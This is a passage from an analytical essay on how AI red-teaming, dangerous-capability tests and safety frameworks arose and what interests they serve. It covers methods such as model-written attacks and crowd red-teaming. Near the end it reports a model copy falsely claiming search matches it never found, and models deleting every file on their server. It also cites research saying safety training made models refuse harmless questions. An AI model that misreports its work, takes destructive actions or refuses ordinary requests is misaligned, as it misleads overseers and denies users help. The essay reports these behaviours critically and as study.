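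A commenter replied that where no law regulates an activity, the burden of proof falls on people who want regulation, who have to persuade legislators. American drug companies didn't have to prove that their products were both safe and effective until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a disaster that outraged the public.

The replies show that the post is wrong to say flatly that there is no regulation. But Apollo needs laws that require independent audits and then require companies to act on the findings, and a law about AI may do neither. The commenters name one instrument that requires outside evaluations and none that obviously requires action after a bad result. Their point about making legislation easier is plausible, and drafting records could confirm it. But a legislature that adopts tests because they already exist will probably adopt whatever tests companies were willing to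 allow.

The commenters were more divided on independence. One objected to guilt by association, because expertise is scarce and regulators of other industries also hire from the firms they oversee, but conceded that fear of losing access was a much better criticism.

The plan could also have changed gradually without anyone abandoning it. One participant in the forum discussion *What's the deal with evals* speculates that funders like evaluations partly because a finished test gives them something concrete to show, and partly because AI companies like evaluations too. If that is right, funding goes to the safety projects that companies find easiest to accept. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, considers evaluations an important part of AI policy but worries that incentives favour the less helpful ones and that inaction is becoming normal.

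### How testing could serve the companies

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that companies gain legitimacy from evaluations. A formal technical standard is an agreed way of carrying out a technical process. People trust it because specialists wrote it and because those it affects, such as manufacturers, customers and regulators, could take part. The International Organization for Standardization has voting rules, requirements for balanced representation, and procedures for handling opposing views.

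In other fields, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check products against it, but in AI, evaluations come first and stand in for the standard. If a company writes its own test of whether a chatbot is safe for children and publishes a good score, it looks like an authority on child safety, though no parent or child-protection specialist had to approve the questions. According to Abdu and Jacobs, this moves authority from regulation to evaluations, and from specialists in consumer protection, civil rights and privacy to specialists in AI. Because nobody has agreed on which tests count, companies can choose the ones that suit them.

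These accounts rely mostly on public statements. OpenAI describes itself as "leading the way in safety" and cites its own work on child safety, bias and elections. In June 2025 the US government announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evaluations central to its work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that AI testing was far less developed than car and aeroplane testing, and that measurement therefore needed funding.

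Abdu and Jacobs read Amodei's testimony as an argument for delaying regulation. But in the passage they quote, Amodei asks for money to make a testing and auditing regime effective, which a sincere supporter of the 2023 plan would also do. Abdu and Jacobs explain convincingly how a company benefits when people mistake its tests for standards, but this doesn't show that companies test for that reason.

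Abdu and Jacobs also acknowledge that formal standards have often served industry. Large firms have promoted complicated standards to keep competitors out, and from around the 1980s small groups of companies set standards without consulting everyone affected. Abdu and Jacobs do not oppose evaluation, but they want the public to have a say in the standards before the tests follow.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the vocabulary of safety engineering has been co-opted. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and are mainly concerned with military uses of AI. In the older practice, as they describe it, a society decides democratically how much risk it will accept, and engineers then show that a system stays within that limit. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr suggested an upper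 limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

The engineers make their argument in a *safety case*, which sets out the evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set the target, when a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target already agreed. Other AI safety cases are meant to show that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define catastrophe or give a probability.

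The meaning of red-teaming has changed as well. In cybersecurity, it tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to an attack. Khlaaf and Myers West think the nearest engineering equivalent to what AI companies do is stress-testing, which checks how a system handles unusual inputs. Proper stress-testing requires first defining what the system is for.

A numerical example shows what these terms used to guarantee. Engineers grade protective systems by *safety integrity level*. A level 2 system may fail on 0.1% to 1% of the occasions when somebody needs it, and a level 4 system on only 0.001% to 0.01%. The invented tester's failure rate of 0.5% on forged prescriptions falls within level 2, although her upper limit of 1.8% would put the model in level 1. Suppose she wanted to show, with 95% confidence and no failures at all, that the true rate was below 0.01%. She would need n prompts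 such that

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 30,000. The prompts would also have to be a fair sample of real use, and nobody knows how to draw one for a general-purpose chatbot.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a strong case against treating a company's safety framework as an engineering certificate, but they tell us less about motive. They allow that the weakening of safety principles may be inadvertent, and they blame organisations devoted to AI safety as well as companies. Researchers who came from machine learning and had never written a safety case might well have misused the term with no commercial aim. Shevlane et al. and Apollo also say openly that their tests can't guarantee safety.

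Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, ask why people trust safety claims that go beyond what the tests can support. Developers train a model on human judgements of its answers, red-team it, and train it again on the failures. However often they repeat this, they can't cover every case. Complete testing is impossible even for ordinary software. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no branches has 2⁶⁰ possible paths, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 36,000 years. Any claim about prompts that nobody has tried is therefore a prediction from a sample. The safety training is also fragile, since other researchers have undone it by training a model further on fewer than 100 examples.

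Spelda and Stritecky draw their answer from security studies, where *securitisation* means turning an issue into a security matter, which gives certain people the authority to deal with it. The political scientist Didier Bigo drew attention to how routine risk management lets those who carry it out make claims about who or what is safe, whether the subject is migration, health or terrorism. Spelda and Stritecky think red-teaming does this for AI companies. The companies acknowledge that their methods have limits, announce research to overcome them, and point to the testing already under way. The public comes to think of safety as something the companies are managing, and governments accept the procedure in place of a guarantee. Their main example of this result is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave red-teaming an official role until his successor rescinded it in January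 2025.

Spelda and Stritecky consider whether the order might instead reflect a successful partnership between government and industry, but prefer to explain it as securitisation. They cite nothing from the drafting of the order that would settle the matter. An official who had read and believed the 2023 plan might have written much the same text. Spelda and Stritecky also show that developers could have built smaller models for particular jobs, like the one LinkedIn uses to match candidates with vacancies. These are easier to test thoroughly, and existing regulators could oversee them.

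### Does the purpose lead to these practices?

Both top-down accounts face Foucault's objection that the same purpose might have explained the opposite practice equally well.

People who fear catastrophe can favour policies other than testing. The adviser to ControlAI wants a ban, and others might choose licences, an immediate pause, or narrower models. Adding Karnofsky's condition that safety measures shouldn't slow technology unnecessarily makes the explanation for testing much more specific, because anyone who wants to intervene only when necessary needs a way to tell when that is.

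With that condition, the safety account explains why companies set warning marks below the level of real danger, why they test before training is finished, and why Anthropic evaluates versions of its models without safeguards. A customer would have little reason to ask for any of these. The account explains the tests for forged prescriptions much less well, since nobody expects forged prescriptions to kill tens of thousands of people. It also depends on a condition that companies would have wanted anyway, so commercial interests may have shaped the plan from the beginning.

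The profit motive is no more specific. It can discourage testing altogether, and it might have led companies to work through formal standards bodies, which firms in other industries have learned to influence. The corporate account needs the further premises that AI companies were in a hurry, that standards take years to agree, and that a company that writes its own tests keeps control of them. With these premises, it explains why so many results appear as percentages that are easy to advertise, and why companies choose which tests to publish.

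The corporate-instrument account does not easily explain the advice against promising launch dates, or the launch summary in which OpenAI said the new model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Admitting bad news may serve commercial ends by building trust, but if good and bad news both count as evidence of commercial motives, no announcement could count as evidence against them.

Another possibility is that people worried about catastrophe designed some of the tests and companies kept the ones that suited them. That would fit both the LessWrong post and the bottom-up account.

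### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations on the five points that divide explanations of safety testing.

| | If testing is a safety plan | If testing serves the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | Documents about severe harm come before the first tests, which look for that harm | The first tests follow a scandal, a customer's request or a threat of regulation |
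| Change inside firms | Tests get harder as models improve, and testers can overrule product teams | Tests that are easy to present get the money, and product teams can overrule testers |
| The writing of law | Safety planners ask for compulsory audits, including ones that companies oppose | Companies offer their existing routines as the basis for law and resist anything stricter |
| Effect on decisions | Some bad results delay or stop profitable products | Bad results lead to cheap fixes, new wording or higher thresholds |
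| Control of evaluators | Outsiders can publish embarrassing results and still keep their access | Companies choose the evaluators and drop those who cause trouble |

Some of this evidence would be far more informative than the rest. Someone might start out thinking that a company is equally likely to put safety or revenue first when the two conflict. Then the company publishes a safety framework. If 90% of companies that put safety first would do this, and 80% of those that put revenue first, the chance that this company puts safety first rises from 50% to only 53%, because publishing a framework is easy and useful either way.

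Suppose instead that a model does badly on a dangerous-capability test shortly before launch, while a competitor is ready to release its own model. Suppose also that 40% of companies that put safety first would delay by three months, compared with 4% of those that put revenue first. If the company delays, the chance that it puts safety first rises from 50% to 91%. If it launches on time, the chance falls from 50% to 38%. This change is smaller because most safety-first companies in this example would also launch on time.

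## The institutional account: how company routines and law shape each other

Publishing a safety framework reveals little about a company's motives. Sociologists of organisations ask instead who will later accept the document as proof that the company behaves responsibly. On the institutional account, what counts as adequate testing emerges from dealings between companies and officials, so neither the problem engineers first tried to solve nor anyone's general purpose is enough to explain it.

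The fullest version of this account is the theory of *legal endogeneity*, which holds that law takes its content from the organisations it regulates. Edelman developed it in *Working Law* (2016) to explain why racial and sexual inequality at work persisted for fifty years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

### From a vague statute to a complaints procedure

*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) sets out the theory's six stages before applying them to privacy. The first is a *vague law*. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination in employment, but it doesn't define discrimination or tell employers how to avoid it. The courts added to the problem by giving employers a procedure to follow. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court held that merely having a grievance procedure didn't protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment, but suggested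 that a better one might. In 1998, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* turned the suggestion into a formal defence. An employer could now escape liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help on offer.

In the next stage, *professional framing*, personnel managers and company lawyers had to explain what the law required, and they framed the task as avoiding lawsuits. They built *symbolic structures*, such as anti-discrimination policies, training courses, diversity offices and complaints procedures. A symbolic structure displays attention to the law, whether or not it changes who gets hired. Some do have an effect, but a company can give its diversity officer no power, or run a complaints board that rejects every complaint.

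*Managerialisation* follows when people begin to apply the law through these structures. An employee who thinks her manager passed her over because of her race goes to the diversity officer, who may ask for proof and send the case to an internal review team. The process resembles a court case, but company staff decide what the law means, and the employee has few of the protections a court would give her. If she sues, the company uses the procedure in its defence, a stage called *mobilisation*. The two sides may then argue about the procedure instead of the discrimination.

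The last stage is *legal deference*. At first judges mention that the employer has a policy. Later they treat the policy as evidence about whether discrimination occurred, and eventually some treat its existence as proof that it didn't.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this last stage on a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Deference increased over the period, and was most likely when plaintiffs had little clout and when judges had to rule on features of an organisation they couldn't observe. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found in the same data that employers did much better when judges relied on such structures without examining them.

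The link with employers' success is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges who already favoured the employer may have cited its policy to justify their decision, and some employers with good procedures may actually have discriminated less. The rise in deference is harder to explain away, though part of it could have come from employers having more policies to cite.

The finding about unobservable features matters most for AI. A judge in an employment case can at least count how many women a firm has promoted, but an official can't observe how a model would behave in a situation nobody has tried, or whether its testers were careful. If the pattern carries over, officials will probably defer to company procedures in AI even more readily than judges did in employment.

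### The same sequence in privacy law

Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way. He interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at firms that sell compliance tools, and studied product demonstrations and trade literature. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires privacy "by design and by default", but companies can't easily tell what that means in practice. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to give consumers "adequate" notice of how they use data, but has never defined the term. It brings about ten privacy cases a year, so companies have usually settled on their own interpretation long before a court offers one.

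Privacy officers who cared about the law's purpose didn't always control the result. In Waldman's earlier research, these officers tended to see privacy as a matter of trust, while many engineers saw it as a set of choices to offer users. The engineers made decisions case by case and often put speed and efficiency first.

Other legal scholars are less worried about vague terms. Margot Kaminski argues that regulators' guidance is supposed to clarify them, and Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog think lawyers can work out what "adequate" means from the FTC's past settlements. Waldman replies that people inside companies interpret the terms before regulators do, and under pressure from their employers. His interviews are good evidence of how companies interpret the law, but they don't measure how much privacy consumers lose as a result. He also thinks the process is incomplete in privacy and that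 lawmakers can still reverse it.

### Decoupling, imitation and the audit society

The idea that organisations adopt structures for appearances is older than Edelman's theory. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described *decoupling*, in which an organisation adopts the formal structures that outsiders expect but works much as before. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) explain that decoupling can mislead insiders too. In a large company where departments rarely talk to each other and nobody tracks outcomes, staff may sincerely believe that a policy is working.

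A decoupled AI developer could have a competent safety team that ran difficult tests and reported the results honestly, while another department had already set the release date. Every sentence in its system card might be true. To detect the decoupling, a historian would need the dates of the test results and the launch decision, along with some record of what would have happened if the results had been worse.

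Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another. One reason they gave was that managers who can't tell which method works copy an organisation that seems successful or respectable. They also pointed to pressure from governments, and to professionals who share training and carry methods between employers. AI developers have good reason to imitate each other, since nobody knows which tests best predict severe harm. A company writing its first safety framework will probably start by reading a competitor's.

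Two frameworks may be alike because their writers faced the same problem, so resemblance alone doesn't prove imitation. Matching arbitrary details are better evidence. Suppose ten warning thresholds would be equally defensible for some test, and five companies each choose one independently. The chance that all five choose the same threshold is (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If they do match, either somebody copied or all five took the threshold from a common source, such as the outside organisation that wrote the test.

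Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) examines what happens when inspectors check an organisation's own controls over an activity instead of the activity itself. Power called auditing a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. Mökander's *Auditing of AI* (2023) describes how financial auditors moved towards checking controls. They used to compare past transactions with a fixed standard, but from the 1980s they increasingly assessed how a company managed its risks and advised it on how to do so better.

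In AI, an auditor could approve the invented compliance file on forged prescriptions without testing the model with any prompts. The comfort audits provide may still be worth having, and Mökander thinks regular, open audits can build trust between parties with competing interests.

Checking controls can also be sensible. If the auditor wrote 400 prompts herself, she would mostly learn about those prompts, whereas examining how the company chooses its prompts might expose a weakness in every test it runs. Safety inspectors in other industries examine procedures and workplace culture because most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than broken parts. Mökander therefore wants audits of AI companies' processes to be combined with direct tests of their systems. Without the direct tests, an audit can become a formality that makes people feel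 safer than they are.

### A formal model of proxy compliance

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use game theory to explain why a company might produce all the expected documents and still do too little to reduce harm. They call this *proxy compliance*. In their model, an AI vendor decides how open its system is to auditing and how much work it puts into reducing harm. A customer sees both, buys the system if it meets a required minimum of openness, and then decides how closely to monitor it. Regulators can punish the vendor only if somebody has evidence of harm, which is more likely when the system is more open to auditing and the customer monitors it more closely.

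The vendor sets its openness, t, exactly at the minimum, because any more would cost money and give regulators more evidence against it. The customer monitors less when changing supplier would be expensive. For example, a hospital that has built its record-keeping around one chatbot gains little from discovering faults, because the vendor knows the hospital won't leave. Less monitoring produces less evidence, which gives the vendor less reason to prevent harm.

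With most of the constants set to 1, as in Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the two choices are

e = 1 − exp(−t − m)/(1 + m) + Δ

m = (θ − e) exp(−t − m)/(1 + s).

Here θ is the probability of harm if the vendor does nothing, s is the cost of switching supplier, and Δ is the extra risk of punishment that comes from independent audits. The vendor's work lowers the probability of harm to θ − e, and e can't exceed θ. The formula divides by 1 + m because the vendor foresees that preventing more harm will give the customer less reason to look for faults.

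In the example, θ is 0.6 and the required minimum for t is 0.2. With a switching cost of 9 and no independent audit, the probability of harm is 0.37. Lowering the switching cost to 1 reduces it to 0.27, and adding a strong independent audit reduces it to zero. Lock-in makes the problem worse but doesn't create it, since the probability of harm is still about 0.21 when the switching cost, s, is zero.

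Burnat and Davidson also note that a customer with little to lose from harm won't monitor much, even if it could easily switch. This matters for the severe risks in frontier safety frameworks, because if a stranger uses a model to help build a weapon, the harm probably won't fall on the hospital that bought the chatbot. In the worked example, a customer with nothing at stake doesn't monitor at all, and the probability of harm is 0.42 whatever the switching cost. Making it easier to change supplier wouldn't lower that probability, and prevention would depend on independent audits, compulsory incident reports or liability for the harm itself.

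The equations show that proxy compliance could be a rational strategy, but not how common it is. Burnat and Davidson collected no new data and chose their numbers for illustration. They also left out competition between vendors and the effect of a damaged reputation on later sales, either of which could give a vendor more reason to prevent harm. They cite earlier research that found widespread partial compliance with the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House, and reporting that served as marketing. Proxy compliance could explain those findings, but so could disorganisation or a shortage of staff.

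In this model, the customer monitors very little when it is locked in and not at all when the vendor has removed every risk, so a researcher would need data on actual harm to tell these cases apart. Burnat and Davidson also warn that audits can become proxy compliance, since an auditor and the company it audits may both want to look rigorous.

### When the procedures come before the statute

Edelman's theory begins with a statute, but AI developers wrote safety frameworks before any statute required them. Read strictly, the theory can't explain why they did.

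Her earlier work allows for a looser reading. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), she asked why a growing number of American employers had given non-union staff due-process protections, or fair procedures for handling disputes, when neither the government nor a union required it. She argued that law influences employers indirectly as well as through commands. Civil rights law had made employers unsure whether their old practices were legal, and they adopted formal procedures to protect themselves. Those employers were still subject to a civil rights statute, however.

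Privacy law is a closer parallel. In *The New Privacy Law*, Waldman describes a first wave in which American companies largely regulated themselves and published privacy policies. Then, within three years, members of Congress introduced eleven comprehensive privacy bills and state legislators introduced forty. Nearly all of them gave people rights over their data and relied on companies' internal compliance for continuing oversight. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, he notes that it is unusual for such politically divided states to agree on one approach. He looks for part of the explanation in what companies were already doing, because he thinks the common explanation, that legislators took their ideas from Europe or California, is incomplete.

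An expected law might therefore play the part of a vague one. Suppose a company thinks a law will come with probability q, would gain b from having its own procedure accepted as the standard, and would spend c on creating and following that procedure. It has a reason to start early if

qb > c.

Spending $5 million for a possible $50 million gain is worthwhile if the probability of the gain is above 10%. People at the leading AI companies certainly had legislation in mind. Many of them signed the 2023 plan for testing extreme risks, which discussed the draft EU AI Act.

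Almost any voluntary act can be explained as preparation for some future law. Better evidence would be internal advice that mentions a particular bill, or frameworks that borrow a draft bill's wording soon after it appears. The inequality also implies that if companies wrote frameworks because they expected legislation, they should weaken them when legislation becomes less likely. Companies that mainly feared a catastrophe would not have that reason to weaken theirs.

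Edelman draws the stages as a spiral, so a statute may already reflect what companies were doing before it. AI companies might have entered the spiral at a different point. This would reconcile the theory with the dates that don't seem to fit it, but if the process can start anywhere, the order of events can no longer count against the theory. The case for it then depends mostly on showing that the final stage occurs, in which officials accept a company's procedures as evidence of compliance.

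### How a structure for show can acquire force

People can use a company's written policy even if the company adopted it for appearances. Waldman accepts that an anti-discrimination policy can be a first step towards changing a company's habits. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on research into employees who change an organisation by expressing what they want in its own official language. For example, a tester who wants to delay a launch for two weeks can cite the company's published framework instead of her own misgivings. Her manager may still overrule her, but then has to explain why the framework doesn't apply.

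Once a company had published a privacy policy, the FTC could also hold the company to it. Waldman writes that the agency's clearest privacy rule is that companies must not lie, and scholars agree that most of its privacy cases concern broken promises. The FTC has also sometimes treated written disclosure as insufficient. In 2009 it alleged that the retailer Sears had not adequately told customers that its software would monitor them, even though a long licence agreement described the monitoring.

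A safety framework could acquire force in the same way. If a developer promises to run a particular test before every release and then skips it, a regulator can point to a specific broken promise. A promise to keep risks "acceptable" would be much harder to enforce. Company lawyers know this and may respond by changing "will" to "may" in the next version. Successive versions of a framework can therefore show whether its promises are becoming more or less specific.

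### What the account predicts

Under the institutional account, the first tests could have come from various sources, such as engineers or safety planners. The account predicts that the tests that last will be those that an outsider can easily confirm took place. It also predicts that lawyers and compliance staff inside companies will gain more say over what counts as a sufficient test, and that companies' frameworks will become more alike, even in details that nobody has a good reason to prefer.

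The institutional account predicts that laws will require developers to have a testing procedure and follow it, without setting a limit on the harm their models may cause. The corporate-instrument account predicts similar laws, but implies that companies pressed for them. On the institutional account, an official with no better definition of adequate testing might adopt the companies' definition without being lobbied. Drafting records could show which happened.

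Test results should affect company decisions mainly where someone outside the company can check how it responds. Unless evaluators have independent access, they should spend more time reviewing procedures and less time testing models. Burnat and Davidson expect the gap between companies' own figures and outsiders' measurements to narrow when evaluators have that access.

If a regulator penalised a developer because its model had failed an independent test, even though the developer's paperwork was complete, that would be strong evidence against the account. So would a law that capped harm at a numerical level no company had previously used as a limit.

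## Where red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests came from

The bottom-up and top-down accounts depend on who ran the first tests, while the institutional account is compatible with almost any answer. Red-teaming and dangerous-capability testing began among different people, so the question needs a separate answer for each.

### Soldiers, hackers and moderators

Appointing someone to take the other side is much older than computing. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, traces the idea to the devil's advocates of the Catholic Church, to war games, and to the "tiger teams" that checked the reliability of aerospace vehicles. The name "red team" is more recent. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, reports that the US military was using it by the 1960s, when a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played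 the United States.

Military commanders and planners asked for red-team exercises to learn how an enemy might behave and where their own side was fooling itself. Military red teams therefore worked outside normal procedures, and the US Army's red-teaming handbook warned against taking answers from a checklist. Feffer and colleagues also cite two security researchers who wrote in 2000 that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who treat it as one may reveal less about their weak points. An AI company that files its red-teaming results as proof of compliance is using the method in a way that earlier practitioners advised against.

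Much of the talent in computer security came from people who had tested systems uninvited. In the 1980s hackers broke into networks, and newspapers and governments treated them as criminals. During the 1990s some of them, the "white hats", worked openly with companies. By the end of the decade "grey hats" were using mailing lists such as Bugtraq to publish the faults they found and shame companies into fixing them. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of L0pht, a hacker collective, to testify about the need for stronger security.

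Companies took longer to accept hackers' help. In the mid-2000s, web firms began updating their software continually, which left less time for testing before each release, and they came to depend on outsiders to report faults. By the early 2010s, Google and Facebook were paying for these reports through *bug bounties*. Until then, most companies had been more likely to threaten hackers than reward them. This is one of the clearest recorded cases of companies adopting a technique that hackers had first used against their wishes. They did so when a change in their own business made it useful, and they took only the part they needed, paying for fault reports without offering the hackers job security.

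A harassment campaign can do damage on a social media platform even when the software works as designed, so in the 2010s security staff had to deal with users' behaviour as well as break-ins. Platforms asked users to flag offensive posts, outsourced the reviewing to cheaper workers in poorer countries, and built filters to catch some of the posts automatically. Users who flag a post have to pick a category such as harassment, hate speech or explicit content, regardless of their actual objection.

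Similar categories appeared later in AI testing. When OpenAI had experts attack its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, the risks they identified included harassment and explicit content. AI companies may have borrowed the moderators' categories along with their methods, but they could also have arrived at them independently because the harms were the same.

### Attacks on AI models, 2018 to 2023

Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. Singh and colleagues describe a mixed group of experts who had to think like attackers and looked for offensive and false output as well as security holes. In 2020, a group of companies, academics and nonprofits led by OpenAI published a report on how to verify what developers claim about safety, security, fairness and privacy. It presented red-teaming as one way for institutions to scrutinise AI systems. So some people in the field wanted red-teaming as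 a form of assurance by 2020, well before the best-known exercises with language models. This contradicts a strict bottom-up account, in which nobody thinks about wider uses until the engineers have finished.

Developers then described three exercises in 2022. DeepMind's came first, in February. Its researchers worried that manual testing depends on how inventive the tester is, and that an unimaginative one could miss something serious. They used a language model to write the attacks instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of case studies from an industry body, sets out the procedure:

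1. A "red-team" model writes questions that are likely to draw a harmful answer.
2. The model under test, a chatbot version of DeepMind's Gopher, answers them.
3. A scoring model picks out the questions that led to harmful answers.

The researchers generated about 500,000 opening questions this way, looking for offensive replies, leaked data, contact details the model shouldn't have given out, and bias against particular groups.

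OpenAI's report on DALL·E 2 followed in April. In August Anthropic reported on red-teaming by crowd workers, who had decided for themselves what counted as harmful. It published all 38,961 of their attacks to help others test their models.

Singh and colleagues and the Forum describe all three exercises as attempts to find faults, without mentioning customers or laws. This supports the bottom-up account, but research papers are poor evidence of commercial motives. One company practitioner did give Singh and colleagues a commercial motive in 2023. The practitioner explained that social media posts come from users, while a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model and people may hear them as the company speaking, so the company needs a higher standard for them.

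Commercial plans are easier to see in the tests of GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022. The Forum counts 41 experts, while Gillespie and colleagues put the number above 50. The experts' fields ranged from nuclear risk to education. OpenAI chose these fields partly because earlier models had shown risks there and partly because users were becoming interested in using its models there.

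Microsoft learned of GPT-4 that October and expected its own teams to want it for their products. More than 20 specialists from around the company probed the raw model, with no fixed list of risks. While Microsoft was developing Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4, a group of more than 50 people attacked it in weekly rounds and passed their findings to the staff who worked on measurement and fixes. Those staff expanded the examples into larger data sets to measure how often a fault occurred.

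People at Microsoft looked for faults because a launch was coming, as they do in ordinary quality control. They were not finding a commercial use for an existing test, and the corporate account is right about that much. But the first round had an open brief, which is sensible for finding unknown faults but poorly suited to producing a figure for an advertisement.

The public red-teaming exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023 had several purposes from the start. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, ran it with Humane Intelligence, SeedAI and partners from industry, government and civil society. The White House had announced in May that leading developers would take part, and in July several of them promised the White House they would test their models for safety. Participants looked for 21 kinds of fault, including factual errors, bias and misdirection,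 in models from eight developers. They scored points as in *capture the flag*, a contest in which hackers solve security challenges. The organisers later published conversations that had produced harmful content, and Humane Intelligence built a bug-bounty programme on them in 2024.

Organisers of other public events had their own reasons for holding them. One practitioner who helped set up a competition told Singh and colleagues that a broad range of people should keep defining what safety means. In the AI Democracy Projects, election officials and other experts judged how five leading models answered questions about voting. At an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, participants attacked models and also tried them out for everyday purposes in Black life, so the event was partly a lesson in using AI.

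Singh and colleagues approve of such events but object that the public has no say in what companies build and can judge models only after they are built. Their criticism is, if anything, more credible because one of the two organisations behind their report runs the AI Vulnerability Database, a partner in the DEF CON exercise.

By the summer of 2023, hackers, teachers, companies and the White House were all getting something out of the same sort of exercise.

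### One name for very different exercises

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether "red-teaming" was a precise enough term to base a rule on. They compared six exercises that companies or organisers had described publicly. The table adds some details from Singh and colleagues and from the Forum.

| Exercise | Who attacked | What they looked for | What the public could see |
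|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Another language model | Offensive replies, leaked data, bias | Examples |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | Crowd workers | Whatever they judged harmful | All 38,961 attacks |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Outside experts | Risks in their own fields | Examples |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Company specialists | Faults in the raw model, then in the product | No examples |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | Biosecurity experts | Help with biological weapons | No examples, for security reasons |
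| DEF CON 2023 | Conference participants | 21 set kinds of fault | No examples at first, a data set later |

The choice of red-teamers affects what they find. Some of the experts worked with a model over six or seven months, while members of the crowdsourced teams had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some crowdsourced members kept using whatever kind of attack they found easy.

Suppose a crowd worker has 40 minutes and each attempt takes five. She can get the model to insult somebody 30% of the time, but to help with fraud only 2% of the time. Eight attempts at insults would give her 2.4 successes on average, while eight attempts at fraud would give her a 15% chance of even one. A company that asks her for harmful answers of any kind will collect many insults and learn little about fraud.

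Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks, which varied just as much. In 20, people worked by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. The rest described automatic searches for a prompt that worked, or attacks on one part of a model or its training. Feffer and colleagues distinguish *dissentive* risks, where people disagree about what counts as harmful, as with hate speech, from *consentive* risks, which are things they think no properly working model should ever do, such as leaking private information. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with the first kind and 19 only with the second. The team argues that researchers spend too much effort on dissentive risks, and that attempts to reduce them have produced models that refuse harmless questions, such as where to buy a can of Coke.

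*Security theatre* means visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues asked whether the term applied to red-teaming, because President Biden's executive order on AI had mentioned the practice eight times without specifying which risks the testers should look for, who should take part, or what should happen after a bad result. The testers found risky behaviour in all six exercises they reviewed, and no developer decided against releasing its model. It was often unclear from public reports whether the developer had fixed the problem.

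Their answer is milder than the question suggests. They write that in every case red-teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they think using the word "red-teaming" to answer every worry a regulator might have comes close to theatre. They could study only what had been made public, and they concede that companies may do good work in private. The Forum's own document was one of their sources for four of the six exercises.

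That 2023 document defines red-teaming as a structured process of probing AI systems and products for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". This definition is broad enough to cover rude replies, biology instruction that helps a terrorist, and unprotected servers. The Forum admits that people are unclear about what the term covers, and most of the document describes work its members had already done. It seems to have based the definition on existing practices, as both the bottom-up and the institutional accounts would predict.

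Some security professionals dislike the borrowed name "red-teaming." One told Singh and colleagues that his job as a red-teamer was to tell people they needed a risk assessment, never to attack models.

### Working back from a catastrophe

Dangerous-capability tests have a shorter history, but the worry behind them, that AI could cause a catastrophe, came years before any model worth testing for it. A community concerned with the risks of advanced AI began to form in the early 2000s. Many of its members also belonged to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with one's money and career. They argued on web forums, advised students on careers, made forecasts and ran prize competitions, and some went to work for AI companies. In 2022 the community received large grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that soon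 went bankrupt.

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led ARC Evals, the testing team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The team later became a separate organisation, METR. In her 2023 talk to effective altruists, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes assumed that everyone in the room knew about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or ruin its future. She thought it should be somebody's job to look at models and "decide if they're going to kill us", and her team was trying to take on that job.

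In her method, testers start with a story about how a disaster could happen and work out what a model would have to be able to do for the story to come true. They then look for tasks that would reveal this ability. Many of the stories included self-proliferation, in which a model spreads copies of itself, so the team tested for that first, calling it *autonomous replication*.

In the talk, Barnes showed an OpenAI model called text-davinci-003 attempting one of these tasks. It had to improve the program that let it use a computer by adding a reminder of how much more text it could take in. The model sensibly asked a copy of itself to find the right place in the code. The copy ran a search and found nothing. It checked the result, found nothing again, then reported that it had found some matches and wrote a summary of them. Models of this kind also tended to delete all the files on the server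 they were running on.

Barnes's team wanted to know how far the model was from being dangerous, so its incompetence at replicating was reassuring. A red-teamer who makes a model misbehave has found something to repair, but this result gave developers little to fix, because Barnes didn't want anyone to make the model better at replicating. It would also have been no use to a sales department.

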